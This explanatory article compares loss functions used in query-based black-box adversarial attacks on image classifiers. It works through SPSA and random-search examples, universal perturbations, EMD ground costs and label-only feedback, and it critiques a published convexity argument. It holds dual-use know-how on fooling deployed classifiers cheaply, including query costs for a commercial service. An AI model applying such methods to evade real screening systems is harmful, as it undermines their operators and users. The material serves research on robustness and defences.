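# Loss functions in query-based adversarial attacks: Hamming, KL divergence, cross-entropy and earth mover's distance

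## What a query-based attack sees and what its loss does

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gives the wrong answer for it. The input is usually a photograph that looks the same to a person after the change, but the classifier's label goes from, say, "cat" to "dog". In the white-box setting, the attacker has the classifier's parameters and can use them to compute which way to change each pixel. A black-box attacker has no access to parameters or gradients and can only submit inputs and read the classifier's answers. A query-based attack submits an input, adjusts it based on the answer, and repeats this, often thousands of times.

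Before adjusting the input, the attacker uses a loss function of their choice to turn the classifier's output into a single number to minimize. Hamming distance counts the positions at which two vectors differ. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and cross-entropy come from information theory and compare probability distributions. Earth mover's distance (EMD) measures the work needed to turn one distribution into another by moving probability between classes. How much the choice of loss matters depends on what the classifier returns and how the search uses the number.

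### The attacker's task

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) define the task for images in *Square Attack*. An image x is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and the classifier scores each of K classes and picks the highest-scoring one. If y is the correct label, an adversarial example is another image x̂ that the classifier assigns to a class other than y and whose distance from x, ‖x̂ − x‖, is at most a preset limit ε. The distance is usually the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any entry, or the L2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the change. With an L∞ limit of 0.05, for example, no pixel value may change by more than 5% of its range.

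That is an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured only targeted attacks, which they point out are strictly harder.

Papers also define success differently for untargeted attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues require a predicted label other than the correct one. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, define an adversarial example as an input whose predicted label differs from the prediction on the original. The two criteria agree when the classifier labels the clean image correctly. When it doesn't, the clean image already meets the first criterion, and an attack can meet the second by changing the prediction to the correct label.

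Most attacks tailor a perturbation to one input. A universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern p that the attacker adds to every input, aiming to fool the model on most of them. *Decision-BADGE* (Yu, Jeon and Hwang, 2023) writes this aim as a sum over N images. Each term is the dot product of the model's labels before and after adding p, written as one-hot vectors (1 at the chosen class, 0 elsewhere). The product is 1 if the label stays the same and 0 if it changes, so the sum counts the images whose label is unchanged. The attacker tries to make this count as low as possible with no entry of p larger than ε. The attacker queries the model only while building p, and can then attack a new image just by adding p to it.

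### What comes back from a query

The model returns a number for every class, usually a probability, under score-based feedback, and only its top label under decision-based feedback. Ilyas and colleagues describe an intermediate, partial-information case, where the attacker gets scores for only the top few classes, and give Google's Cloud Vision service as an example.

The gap in cost is large. Ilyas and colleagues attacked one classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with an L∞ limit of 0.05 and a randomly chosen target class for each image:

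| What the classifier returns | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All class probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Each row used a different algorithm, and the last used 100 images where the others used 1,000, so the table does not isolate the effect of feedback. Still, the last attack needed more than two hundred times as many queries as the first, a gap that is hard to attribute to the algorithms alone. The same paper quotes a price for one commercial image-screening service of at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the first attack would cost about $22 and the last nearly $6,500.

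Both figures have since come down. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) wrote that attacks at the time took roughly a thousand to a million queries. Dashtbani and colleagues now put the number at dozens for the best score-based attacks and thousands for decision-based ones.

The gap arises because changing a few pixels slightly nearly always shifts the probability of "cat" a little, perhaps from 0.62 to 0.61. The label stays "cat" across a region of nearby images, until the search reaches the boundary with another class.

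### Loss differences as step sizes

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, divide score-based attacks into those that lower the loss by estimating a gradient and those that lower it by random search. The margin loss, which is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class, is a convenient example for both. It is positive while the classifier is right and negative once it is wrong, so its sign also shows when the attack has succeeded. In the attack loop that *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes, the search continues until the margin drops below zero or the query budget is used up.

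A gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each entry of the input increases. The classical way to estimate it from loss values alone is to raise and lower each entry slightly in turn and take the difference between the two losses. This takes two queries per entry. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 entries, so a single gradient requires 6,144 queries.

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) nudges all the entries at once. Spall (1998), in *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization*, gives the estimate for entry i, in slightly different notation, as

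ĝᵢ = [L(x + δv) − L(x − δv)] / (2δvᵢ)

Here L is the loss, δ is a small number and v is a random vector. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) turns a version of this estimate into an attack, with each vᵢ equally likely to be +1 or −1. The numerator is the same for every entry, so each estimate takes only two queries, whatever the size of the image. The attack averages the estimates from several random vectors, then moves x in the direction that lowers the loss, by a distance set by a step size α. If the result is outside the allowed neighbourhood of the original image, the attack projects it back in.

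In this invented example, an image has three entries, x = (0.50, 0.40, 0.70), and its correct label is "cat". The settings are δ = 0.01, α = 0.005 and ε = 0.03, and the random draw gives v = (+1, −1, +1).

For the first query, x + δv = (0.51, 0.39, 0.71), the classifier returns cat 0.58, dog 0.30, bird 0.12, a margin of 0.28. For the second, x − δv = (0.49, 0.41, 0.69), it returns cat 0.62, dog 0.28, bird 0.10, a margin of 0.34. The difference is −0.06. Dividing by 2δ = 0.02 gives −3, and dividing that by each vᵢ gives the gradient estimate (−3, +3, −3). A step against this estimate with α = 0.005 shifts each entry by 0.015, to (0.515, 0.385, 0.715). The shift is within the limit of 0.03, so the projection changes nothing.

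The sign of the difference determined which of the two opposite directions to take, and its size determined how far to go. The pair of queries could not separate the effects of the three entries, so all three got the same magnitude. For small δ, the estimate for entry i is roughly the true slope at i plus the slopes of all the other entries, each with a random sign. Averaging over many draws of v cancels the terms with random signs and leaves the true slope. Spall reports that under fairly general conditions, SPSA reaches the same statistical accuracy as the one-entry-at-a-time method after the same number of iterations, so using fewer queries per step also reduces the total.

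Natural evolution strategies (NES), the method used in the first row of the table above, is closely related to SPSA. Ilyas and colleagues draw the random vectors from a normal distribution, query at opposite points as before, and multiply the loss difference by the vector, whereas SPSA divides by it. They then average the results and keep only the sign of each entry, so every pixel moves by the same fixed amount. Taking the sign discards the overall size of the loss differences, but their relative sizes still matter because a direction that changed the loss a lot weighs more in the average than one that barely changed it. Uesato and colleagues also tried NES and considered the choice of gradient-free method relatively unimportant.

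In all of these methods, adding a constant to the loss has no effect, and multiplying the loss by a positive factor at most changes the step size. If an attacker adds 5 to the margin, the 5 cancels in the difference. Multiplying the margin by 10 multiplies the estimate by 10, so each entry in the example would move by 0.15 before the projection cut the move back to 0.03. Dividing α by 10 restores the original step. With a sign step, the factor has no effect because only the sign of the estimate is used.

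If the loss takes the same value at both queries, the difference is zero, so the gradient estimate is zero in every entry and the attack uses two queries without changing its input.

This is the normal case with label-only feedback. *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2019) applies the margin loss for a targeted attack to one-hot labels, where it has only two possible values, 1 before success and −1 after it. In the example, both queries return "cat", so a margin computed on the labels would be 1 each time and the difference would be 0. If one of the queries had crossed into "dog", the difference would have been 2 and every entry of the estimate would have had magnitude 100, however narrowly the query crossed. A universal attack has an advantage here because it sums the loss over a batch of images, some of which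 may lie close to a boundary.

### Random search and the order of two values

Random search makes less use of the loss. In *Stochastic Optimization*, Spall (2012) describes it as perhaps the simplest family of methods in the field and lists among its advantages that it needs only loss values. The attacker draws a random change, applies it to the current image and queries once. If the new loss is lower than the best so far, the attacker keeps the change; otherwise, the attacker discards it and draws another.

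*Square Attack* is the best-known example. Each change recolours one square patch at a random position, and the patches shrink on a fixed schedule. The attack clips the result to the size limit, keeps it only if the loss is strictly lower, and stops at the first adversarial example.

Suppose the best margin so far is 0.31. The search accepts a candidate at 0.28 and rejects one at 0.34. It accepts a candidate at 0.3099 just as it would one at 0.05, because it checks only whether the new value is lower. Any transformation that preserves order, such as adding a constant, multiplying by a positive number or taking a logarithm, therefore leaves the search unchanged, given the same random draws.

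Minimising the logarithm of the true-class probability, instead of the probability itself, affects SPSA attacks but not random search on a single image. Drops from 0.62 to 0.58 and from 0.06 to 0.02 are both 0.04 in probability, but in natural logarithms the first is about 0.07 and the second about 1.10. Random search accepts both drops under either loss. An SPSA attack takes equal steps in the two cases if it minimises the probability, but if it minimises the logarithm, its step is about sixteen times longer in the second case.

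When the search for a universal perturbation compares average losses over a batch, a nonlinear transformation of the loss can change which candidate wins, even if it preserves the order of losses on each image. For example, if one candidate has losses of 0.5 and 0.5 on two images and another has 0.1 and 0.8, the second has the lower average, 0.45 against 0.5. If each loss is squared before averaging, the first candidate wins, with an average of 0.25 against 0.325. Adding a constant to every loss or multiplying every loss by a positive factor doesn't change the ranking.

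The factor also has to be the same at both queries. Dashtbani and colleagues designed a defence that breaks this condition. The model multiplies its logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities, by a random factor before returning its output. The top label never changes, but the two loss values are no longer on the same scale, so comparing them can give the wrong order.

Implementations differ in how they handle ties, where a candidate's loss equals the current loss. The rule in *Square Attack* rejects ties, as does the rule given by Javeri and colleagues, while Dashtbani and colleagues describe a search that accepts them. When the model returns probabilities, exact ties are rare, so the difference has little effect. When it returns only labels, nearly every comparison is a tie and the loss gives the search no direction. A search that rejects ties then stays at the same point until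 a candidate happens to flip the label, while one that accepts them moves at random.

### The loss on outputs and the limit on the perturbation

An attack involves two measurements that are easy to confuse because the same distances can serve for either. The loss is computed from the classifier's output, while the perturbation limit applies to the change in its input. Zhao and colleagues separate them in the quantity they minimise, f(x + δ, t) + γD(δ), where δ now stands for the whole perturbation. The first term is the attack loss for target class t. The second measures the size of the perturbation, weighted by γ, and a separate L∞ limit also applies.

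Hamming distance can serve as D or as the loss. As D, it counts the entries that differ between the original image and the altered one. The worked step above changed all three entries, so its Hamming distance is 3, though its L∞ size is only 0.015. Changing one pixel from 0.2 to 0.9 gives a Hamming distance of 1 and an L∞ size of 0.7. As a loss, Hamming distance compares the classifier's answer with the correct label, both written as vectors. EMD can also compare either images or outputs. For images, it measures how much brightness must move between pixels and how far, and for outputs it does the same for probability moving between classes.

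In *Decision-BADGE*, all four distances compare outputs, and an L∞ bound limits the perturbation with each. Score-based attacks commonly limit the perturbation in advance too. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, describes them as minimising a loss inside a ball of fixed radius around the original image. Its general formula for decision-based attacks on single images instead minimises the altered image's distance from the original, while requiring that the altered image always receive a wrong label.

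## The four losses computed on class probabilities

With score-based feedback, the classifier answers each query with K class probabilities, p = (p₁, …, p_K), which add up to 1. From here on, p stands for these probabilities and r for the perturbation. The attacker writes the correct class t as a one-hot vector y, and the loss compares p with y. Because y has a single non-zero entry, cross-entropy, one direction of KL divergence, the Hamming-based loss that Yu and colleagues propose, and EMD with equal costs all reduce to functions of the true-class probability p_t.

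Cross-entropy, KL divergence and EMD measure disagreement with the label, so they rise as the attack progresses, and the attacker maximises them or minimises their negatives. The Hamming-based loss falls because it measures agreement with the label. The update rule of Yu and colleagues moves the perturbation along a random step if that step lowers the loss, so it can use the Hamming-based loss unchanged, but the other three must be negated.

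### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

The cross-entropy between the label and the prediction is −Σ yᵢ log pᵢ. Every term with yᵢ = 0 vanishes, which leaves

cross-entropy = −log p_t

With natural logarithms, this is 0 when the classifier assigns probability 1 to the correct class, about 0.69 at probability 0.5 and about 4.6 at 0.01. It has no upper limit and does not depend on how the remaining probability is spread over the wrong classes.

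The KL divergence between two distributions a and b is KL(a‖b) = Σ aᵢ log(aᵢ/bᵢ), where a term with aᵢ = 0 counts as 0. The order of a and b matters. With the label first, only the true class contributes, so KL(y‖p) = log(1/p_t) = −log p_t, which is the cross-entropy. In general, KL(a‖b) is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of a, which is −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ, and a one-hot vector has zero entropy. An attacker who swaps one loss for the other therefore computes the same number at every query. Any experimental difference between them must come from chance or from a different definition of one of the losses.

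With the prediction first, KL(p‖y) has a zero in the denominator for every wrong class. Softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, gives every class a positive probability, so the divergence is infinite at every query and the attacker has nothing to compare. The usual repair is smoothing, which replaces each 0 in the label with a small number η and the 1 with 1 − (K−1)η. The divergence then becomes

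KL(p‖y_η) = (1 − p_t) log(1/η) − H(p) − p_t log(1 − (K−1)η)

where H(p) is the entropy of the prediction. For small η, the last term is close to zero and the first dominates. The first term is a straight line in p_t, so this version of KL divergence behaves more like the linear losses below than like cross-entropy. The entropy term adds a mild dependence on the wrong classes: for a given p_t, the loss is higher when the rest of the probability sits on one wrong class than when it is spread out. The scale depends on the attacker's choice of η, since log(1/η) is 6.9 for η = 0.001 and 13.8 for η = 0.000001.

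### The Hamming relaxation

Hamming distance needs some adaptation before an attacker can use it on probabilities. Softmax outputs are never exactly 0 or 1, so all K entries of p differ from the label and the count is always K. Yu and colleagues replace the count with a continuous function:

L_H(y, p) = (1/K) Σ max(0, yᵢ + pᵢ − 1)

For a wrong class, yᵢ = 0 and pᵢ − 1 is negative, so the term is 0. For the true class, the term is p_t. The sum is therefore p_t/K.

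This loss measures the opposite of Hamming distance, although Yu and colleagues present it as a form of it. For two binary entries, max(0, a + b − 1) equals 1 only when both are 1, which Yu and colleagues note is the logical "and", whereas Hamming distance equals 1 when the entries differ. The sum of absolute differences, Σ|yᵢ − pᵢ|, is a relaxation that keeps the original meaning. It equals 2(1 − p_t), because the true class contributes 1 − p_t and the wrong classes together contribute the same amount.

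The mix-up of names matters little when the loss is computed on scores. Once the attacker flips the sign of the second version, the two versions differ only by a constant and a positive factor, so the choice between them changes at most the step size. Even this change has little effect in *Decision-BADGE*, because the attack passes its gradient estimates to Adam, an optimizer that divides each step by a running measure of recent gradient sizes.

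Attackers were already using the true-class probability as a loss. *Gradient Aligned Attacks via a Few Queries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) writes the updates of two earlier attacks, NES and SimBA, in terms of this probability. SimBA adds a fixed pattern to the image, keeps it if the true-class probability falls, and otherwise tries subtracting the pattern.

### Earth mover's distance and the ground cost

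EMD is the minimum of Σ T_ij d(i, j) over all transport plans T. A transport plan is a table whose entry T_ij is the amount of probability moved from class i to class j. Its entries are nonnegative, row i sums to pᵢ, and column j sums to yⱼ. The ground cost d(i, j) applies to each unit of probability moved from i to j, and is 0 when i = j.

In *Learning with a Wasserstein Loss*, Frogner, Zhang and colleagues (2015) used EMD as a loss for training classifiers, to their knowledge for the first time. They wanted the loss to reflect that some mistakes are worse than others. ImageNet has separate classes for the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog, which look almost the same, and a loss such as cross-entropy does not distinguish confusing those two from confusing a husky with a truck. With EMD, setting a small ground cost between the two dog classes makes the loss for confusing them small.

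Finding the cheapest plan generally means solving a linear program, and Frogner and colleagues used a faster approximation to avoid it. A one-hot label removes the problem. All the probability has to end up at class t, so the amount moved from i to t must be pᵢ and every other entry of the plan must be 0. *Unimodal-uniform Constrained Wasserstein Training for Medical Diagnosis* (2019) states this as a theorem: only one plan is feasible. Hou, Yu and Samaras (2016), in *Squared Earth Mover's Distance-based Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks*, give the resulting formula:

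EMD(p, y) = Σ pᵢ d(i, t)

EMD here is the average ground distance for a class drawn at random from the classifier's probabilities. It takes K multiplications, so it is no harder to compute here than the other losses.

If the ground distance between any two different classes is 1, EMD equals the total probability of the wrong classes, 1 − p_t. It is then linear in p_t, like the Hamming relaxation. An SPSA attack on scores that minimises p_t/K therefore follows the same path as one that maximises 1 − p_t, given the same random draws and matching step sizes.

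Other costs make EMD depend on which wrong class receives the probability. The standard case is ordered classes with cost |i − j|. Hou and colleagues give the example of age groups. Two networks each give the correct group, "adult", a probability of 0.1, but one puts its highest probability, 0.2, on "baby" and the other puts it on "teen". Cross-entropy is the same for both, but EMD can distinguish them because "teen" is closer to "adult" than "baby" is.

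For ordered classes with cost |i − j|, EMD also equals the sum of the absolute differences between the cumulative probabilities of p and y, as *Deep Ordinal Regression using Optimal Transport Loss and Unimodal Output Probabilities* (2020) notes. Hou and colleagues square those differences because squaring usually speeds up gradient descent. This gives a different loss, which is no longer linear in p.

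Frogner and colleagues showed in an experiment on handwritten digits that the ground cost affects which wrong digits a model assigns probability to. They set the cost of mistaking digit i for digit j to |i − j| raised to a power and trained a separate model for each power. As the power approaches 0, the cost of every mistake approaches 1, and the models put nearly all their probability on the true digit. As the power increases, the predictions spread to neighbouring digits and eventually towards a uniform distribution.

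An attacker maximises the same quantity, so the costs steer the search towards high-cost classes. *Directional Adversarial Training for Cost Sensitive Deep Learning Classification Applications* (Terzi, Susto and Chaudhari, 2019) uses this in adversarial training, a defence in which a network learns from perturbed images. Its inner search uses white-box gradients to find the allowed perturbation that maximises EMD, with an added entropy term. The network then learns from the perturbed image with ordinary cross-entropy. The costs come from WordNet, a database of word meanings, so turning a cat into a truck counts for more than turning a cat into a dog.

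Terzi and colleagues' trained networks made more errors under attack when the EMD costs were steeper. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one network's error was 34.5% when the inner search maximised cross-entropy, 34.6% when it maximised EMD with the plain WordNet costs, and 39.8% when those costs were raised to the tenth power. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the corresponding figures were 70.4%, 70.2% and 92.6%. With steep costs, the inner search probably passes over mistakes between similar classes, which are the easiest to cause, so the network gets little practice in resisting them. The researchers partly intended this, since they wanted robustness between dissimilar classes and accepted less of it between similar ones. The figures fit the formula, but they describe trained networks and so give only indirect evidence about EMD as an attack loss.

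The formula also gives the slope of EMD with respect to each logit. For the logit of class j, it is

pⱼ [d(j, t) − EMD]

When all costs are 1, the bracket equals p_t for every wrong class, so raising any wrong class's logit raises EMD. When costs are unequal, raising a wrong class's logit raises EMD only if that class costs more than the current EMD. Suppose class 1 of four is correct, the cost is |i − j| and p = (0.45, 0.15, 0.05, 0.35). EMD is 0.15 + 0.10 + 1.05 = 1.30. Class 2 has a cost of 1, so raising its logit lowers EMD, and the attacker would reject the change even though it lowers the probability of the correct class.

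Most image classes have no natural order, so a cost based on their numbering is arbitrary. CIFAR-10 lists its classes as airplane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. If the cost between classes i and j is |i − j|, moving probability from "airplane" to "truck" counts nine times as much as moving it to "car".

### One change in the probabilities under each loss

Suppose there are four classes, class 1 is correct, and an attack changes the predicted probabilities from (0.70, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05) to (0.50, 0.40, 0.06, 0.04). The classifier still predicts class 1, but the gap between classes 1 and 2 has shrunk from 0.55 to 0.10.

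| Loss | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, equal to KL(y‖p) | 0.357 | 0.693 | +0.336 |
| KL(p‖y), smoothed with η = 0.001 | 1.160 | 2.445 | +1.285 |
| Hamming relaxation, p_t/4 | 0.175 | 0.125 | −0.050 |
| EMD, every move costs 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| EMD, cost \|i − j\| | 0.50 | 0.64 | +0.14 |

All five values change in the attacker's favor. The Hamming relaxation and EMD with equal costs both change because p_t fell by 0.20, which the Hamming relaxation divides by four. The change in the last row is smaller than the one above it because the attack also moved some probability out of the higher-cost classes. Class 2 gained 0.25 at a cost of 1, class 3 lost 0.04 at a cost of 2 and class 4 lost 0.01 at a cost of 3, so EMD rose by 0.25 − 0.08 − 0.03 = 0.14.

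With cost |i − j|, the loss can rank two predictions in the wrong order. At (0.70, 0.01, 0.01, 0.28), the probability of the correct class is the same as at the start, but EMD is 0.87. The second prediction in the table has an EMD of only 0.64, although the predicted class is close to changing. An attacker who maximises this EMD would go back to a true-class probability of 0.70 to gain the extra 0.23. Cross-entropy, the Hamming relaxation and EMD with equal costs all give the second prediction in the table the higher loss.

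### Sensitivity, and the images that dominate a batch

The choice among losses that depend on p_t alone affects only gradient estimates and averages over a batch, because both depend on the slope of the loss.

With two classes, the true class's probability is p_t = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the true class's logit minus the other class's logit. If m falls by a small amount δ, cross-entropy rises by about (1 − p_t)δ. The EMD with equal ground distances, which is 1 − p_t, rises by about p_t(1 − p_t)δ, and the Hamming relaxation falls by about p_t(1 − p_t)δ/K.

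| True-class probability | Slope of cross-entropy | Slope of the linear loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

The linear loss equals 1 − e^(−cross-entropy), so by the chain rule its slope is p_t times that of cross-entropy for any number of classes. On a single image, the exact gradients of the two losses therefore point in the same direction and differ only in length.

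In a batch, the factor p_t acts as a weight on each image. Images the classifier gets right with high confidence have little influence under either kind of loss. Cross-entropy gives the most weight to images the classifier gets badly wrong. The linear losses give the most weight to images near the boundary, with p_t around 0.5, and almost none to images with p_t near 0 or 1.

A linear loss and cross-entropy can disagree about a step with as few as two images. Suppose that in a two-class problem the true-class probability p_t is 0.51 on image A, which the classifier gets right, and 0.02 on image B, which it gets wrong. A candidate step lowers A's margin by 0.1 and raises B's by 0.1. On A, p_t falls to 0.485, so the classifier now gets A wrong too. On B, p_t rises to 0.022, and the classifier still gets B wrong. The sum of the two probabilities falls by about 0.023, so an attacker with a linear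 loss accepts the step. Cross-entropy rises by 0.050 on A but falls by 0.098 on B, so an attacker who maximises the summed cross-entropy rejects the step, although it would have left both images misclassified.

This example favours the linear losses, whose average over a batch is a smoothed count of the images the classifier gets right. But the weight that cross-entropy puts on fooled images may still be useful. A universal perturbation has to work on images that the attacker never queried, and pushing the fooled images further past the boundary may help it do so.

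Cross-entropy is clearly better for targeted attacks, where the attacker wants to raise the probability of a chosen class, which usually starts close to zero. At a target probability of 0.001, the slope towards the target is 0.999 for cross-entropy and about 0.001 for the linear loss. Yu and colleagues define their targeted loss as one minus the Hamming relaxation, which has this same weak slope at the start when computed on scores. A larger step size can compensate on one image, but in a batch, the few images that already have a higher target probability would dominate the average.

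Training with the linear loss seems to have a similar problem. Hou and colleagues report that gradient descent on plain EMD lowered the predicted probabilities of all classes and ended with uniform predictions, so they added a modified EMD to cross-entropy instead. The linear loss's small slope could partly explain the uniform predictions. With 100 classes and near-uniform predictions, p_t is about 0.01, and the linear loss with equal costs has a hundredth of the slope of cross-entropy.

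### KL divergence from the clean prediction

KL divergence can also compare two predictions without a label. The attacker records the classifier's probabilities on the clean image x, then tries to change the prediction, whether or not it was correct, by searching for a perturbation r that maximises KL(p(x)‖p(x + r)).

Training methods often use this version of the loss. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, trains the network with cross-entropy on clean images and adds a penalty for the largest KL divergence that a perturbation within the limit can cause. *SORA* (2026) describes the search for that perturbation as ten steps of projected gradient ascent on the KL divergence, whereas standard adversarial training uses cross-entropy.

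The gradient gives no direction at the start of the search. The divergence is never negative and equals 0 when r = 0, so r = 0 is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) made this observation, and *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) builds its method on it. Near the clean image, the divergence is approximately ½ rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, and this approximation is the same for r and −r. Both papers therefore use power iteration, a standard technique, to look for the direction of greatest curvature. The later paper found that a single iteration was enough for high performance on several benchmarks.

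In SPSA's difference between two opposite points, a loss that is the same for r and −r cancels, so only the small departures from this symmetry remain. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) works them out for a two-class linear model with weight vector w. For two opposite steps of length ε along w, the divergences differ by

(1/3) p₁p₀(p₁ − p₀) ε³‖w‖³

plus smaller terms. Take p₁ = 0.9 and steps that change the logit margin by 0.1 either way. The formula gives 0.000024. Cross-entropy at the same two points differs by about 0.02, more than 800 times as much. Halving the steps halves the difference in cross-entropy but divides the difference in divergence by eight. Rounding the returned probabilities to three decimals can introduce an error larger than 0.000024.

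That tiny difference still has the sign an attacker wants, because the divergence is larger on the side where the classifier becomes less confident. A one-sided estimate, which compares the loss at r = 0 with the loss after one random step, has a different problem. Any step that changes the prediction raises the divergence, so the attacker would accept steps that make the classifier more confident as readily as steps that make it less confident.

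The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the logits is p(x + r) − p(x), while that of cross-entropy is p(x + r) − y. The KL gradient is zero at the clean image and grows as the perturbation moves the prediction away from p(x). A search that starts from a random perturbation avoids this flat point. If the classifier is nearly certain of the correct class on the clean image, p(x) is close to y and the two gradients are similar.

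Among white-box methods, neither cross-entropy nor KL divergence has a consistent advantage. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) trained networks with TRADES and varied the loss used to search for perturbations. Cross-entropy produced the most robust networks when there was less training data, and KL divergence from the clean prediction produced the most robust ones when there was more. These searches used exact gradients, so they avoided the near-cancellation that affects SPSA.

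The formal objective in *Decision-BADGE* compares the classifier's answers before and after the perturbation, but the algorithm compares its answer on the perturbed image with the true label and never queries the classifier on the clean images. The algorithm as written therefore measures KL divergence from the label and does not start at a point where the loss is flat.

### The convexity argument for the Hamming relaxation

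Yu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for preferring the Hamming relaxation. Their attack estimates directions from random steps, much as SPSA does. They argue that the loss for such a method should be convex, so that the search does not get stuck in local minima, and Lipschitz-continuous, so that it is stable. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, and Lipschitz-continuous if its steepness has a fixed upper limit.

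The relaxation is convex in its two inputs, but the paper's proof doesn't establish this. The proof relies on the function's second derivatives being zero because it consists of flat planes. But the second derivatives don't exist along the crease where the planes meet, and convexity depends on how the planes meet there. The function min(0, a + b − 1) also consists of two planes with zero second derivatives, yet it is concave. The function max(0, a + b − 1) is convex because it is the larger of two linear functions.

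The claimed Lipschitz limit of 1 holds when one input is a fixed label, as it is in the attack, but not when both inputs vary. Between (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1), for example, the term rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of about 0.71, a slope of about 1.41.

Even with these repairs, the two criteria don't distinguish the Hamming relaxation from EMD. EMD to a one-hot label is linear in the probabilities, so it is convex with either sign. It is also Lipschitz-continuous, and Frogner and colleagues give a bound in terms of the largest ground cost. Cross-entropy meets neither criterion, since an attacker minimises its negative, log p_t, which is concave and has an unbounded slope as p_t approaches 0. Yet cross-entropy had the highest success rate on scores in the August 2023 preprint of *Decision-BADGE*.

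The larger gap in the argument is that the attacker chooses r, and the classifier computes the probabilities from it. To rule out local minima in a search over r, the argument needs the loss to be convex in r. But p_t isn't convex in r even for a simple classifier with two classes and a logit margin that is linear in r. In that case p_t follows an S-shaped curve, convex below 0.5 and concave above it.

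Local minima appear once the attacker sums over two images. Let r be a single number between −0.1 and 0.1, and let the margins be 1 − 30r on one image and 2 + 30r on the other. The average true-class probability is 0.81 at r = 0. It falls to 0.56 at r = 0.1, where the classifier gets the first image wrong, and to 0.63 at r = −0.1, where it gets the second wrong. In between, the average peaks near r = −0.017. A search that moves downhill in small steps from r = −0.03 therefore ends at −0.1, the worse of the two minima. Dividing by K to obtain the Hamming relaxation does not change the locations of the peak or the minima.

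When the relaxation is computed on scores, one image can contribute at most 1/K to the sum, however wrong the classifier is about it. With cross-entropy, an image with a true-class probability of one in a million contributes 13.8, about as much as twenty images at 0.5.

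## The four losses computed on labels alone

When the classifier returns only its top label, the attacker can write it as a one-hot vector h with a 1 at the predicted class j. Replacing the probabilities p with h gives a label-only version of each loss from the previous section. The attacker still learns j, and therefore whether it is the correct class t, but not how confident the classifier is. Hamming distance, cross-entropy and KL divergence each have the same value for every wrong class, so each can take only two values on a single image. EMD also takes only two values under one definition, but behaves differently under others.

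### Two values for each image

The Hamming relaxation changes from p_t/K on scores to h_t/K on labels, which is 1/K for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Yu and colleagues give the two values as 0 and 1 and equate the loss with accuracy, which is right apart from the factor 1/K in their formula. Ordinary Hamming distance is 0 for a correct label and 2 for a wrong one, because h and y then differ at the predicted class and the true class.

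Cross-entropy is −log h_t. This is 0 for a correct label, but for a wrong label h_t is 0 and the loss is infinite. The attacker therefore replaces the 0 with a small positive number c, so a wrong label has a loss of log(1/c). KL divergence with the true label first is the same quantity, as it was on scores. With the prediction first, KL divergence behaved differently from cross-entropy on scores, but on labels it gives essentially the same losses. A one-hot prediction has zero entropy, so if the attacker smooths the true label with η = c, the loss is log(1/c) for a wrong label and almost 0 for a correct one.

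Write A for the loss on a correct label and B for the loss on a wrong one. If the classifier gets a share a of a batch right, the average loss is

aA + (1 − a)B = B − (B − A)a

which is a constant plus a multiple of accuracy. The last column of this table gives the change in the average when one image in a batch of 256 goes from right to wrong, with K = 10 and c = 0.0000001.

| Loss | Correct label | Wrong label | Batch average | One image flips |
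|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming relaxation | 1/K | 0 | a/K | −0.0004 |
| Hamming distance | 0 | 2 | 2(1 − a) | +0.0078 |
| Cross-entropy or KL, clipped at c | 0 | log(1/c) | (1 − a) log(1/c) | +0.063 |
| EMD, every move costs 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − a | +0.0039 |

The constant and the factor affect at most the step size, so attackers who used these losses with the same random draws, the right signs and matching step sizes would build the same perturbation. If cross-entropy and the Hamming relaxation perform differently on labels in an experiment, the cause must be chance, a step size that suits one of them better, or code that doesn't follow these definitions.

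The choice of loss also stops affecting which images matter. In the earlier two-image example, a step fooled the classifier on image A and slightly raised the true-class probability on image B, which the classifier already got wrong. With cross-entropy on scores, the attacker rejected that step. With labels alone, the step lowers accuracy from one half to zero, so the attacker accepts it under every loss in the table.

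The same simplification applies to targeted attacks. With the target class in place of the correct one, each loss is a constant plus a multiple of the share of images that the classifier assigns to the target. With labels alone, cross-entropy loses the clear advantage it had on scores when the target probability was low, because target probabilities of 0.001 and 0.4 both produce a 0 in h if another class ranks first.

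All of this follows from the definitions, and *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) shows the same effect for a margin loss on a small three-layer network. The plotted surface is continuous when the loss is computed on the network's raw scores, but discontinuous, with only discrete values, when it is computed on one-hot decisions.

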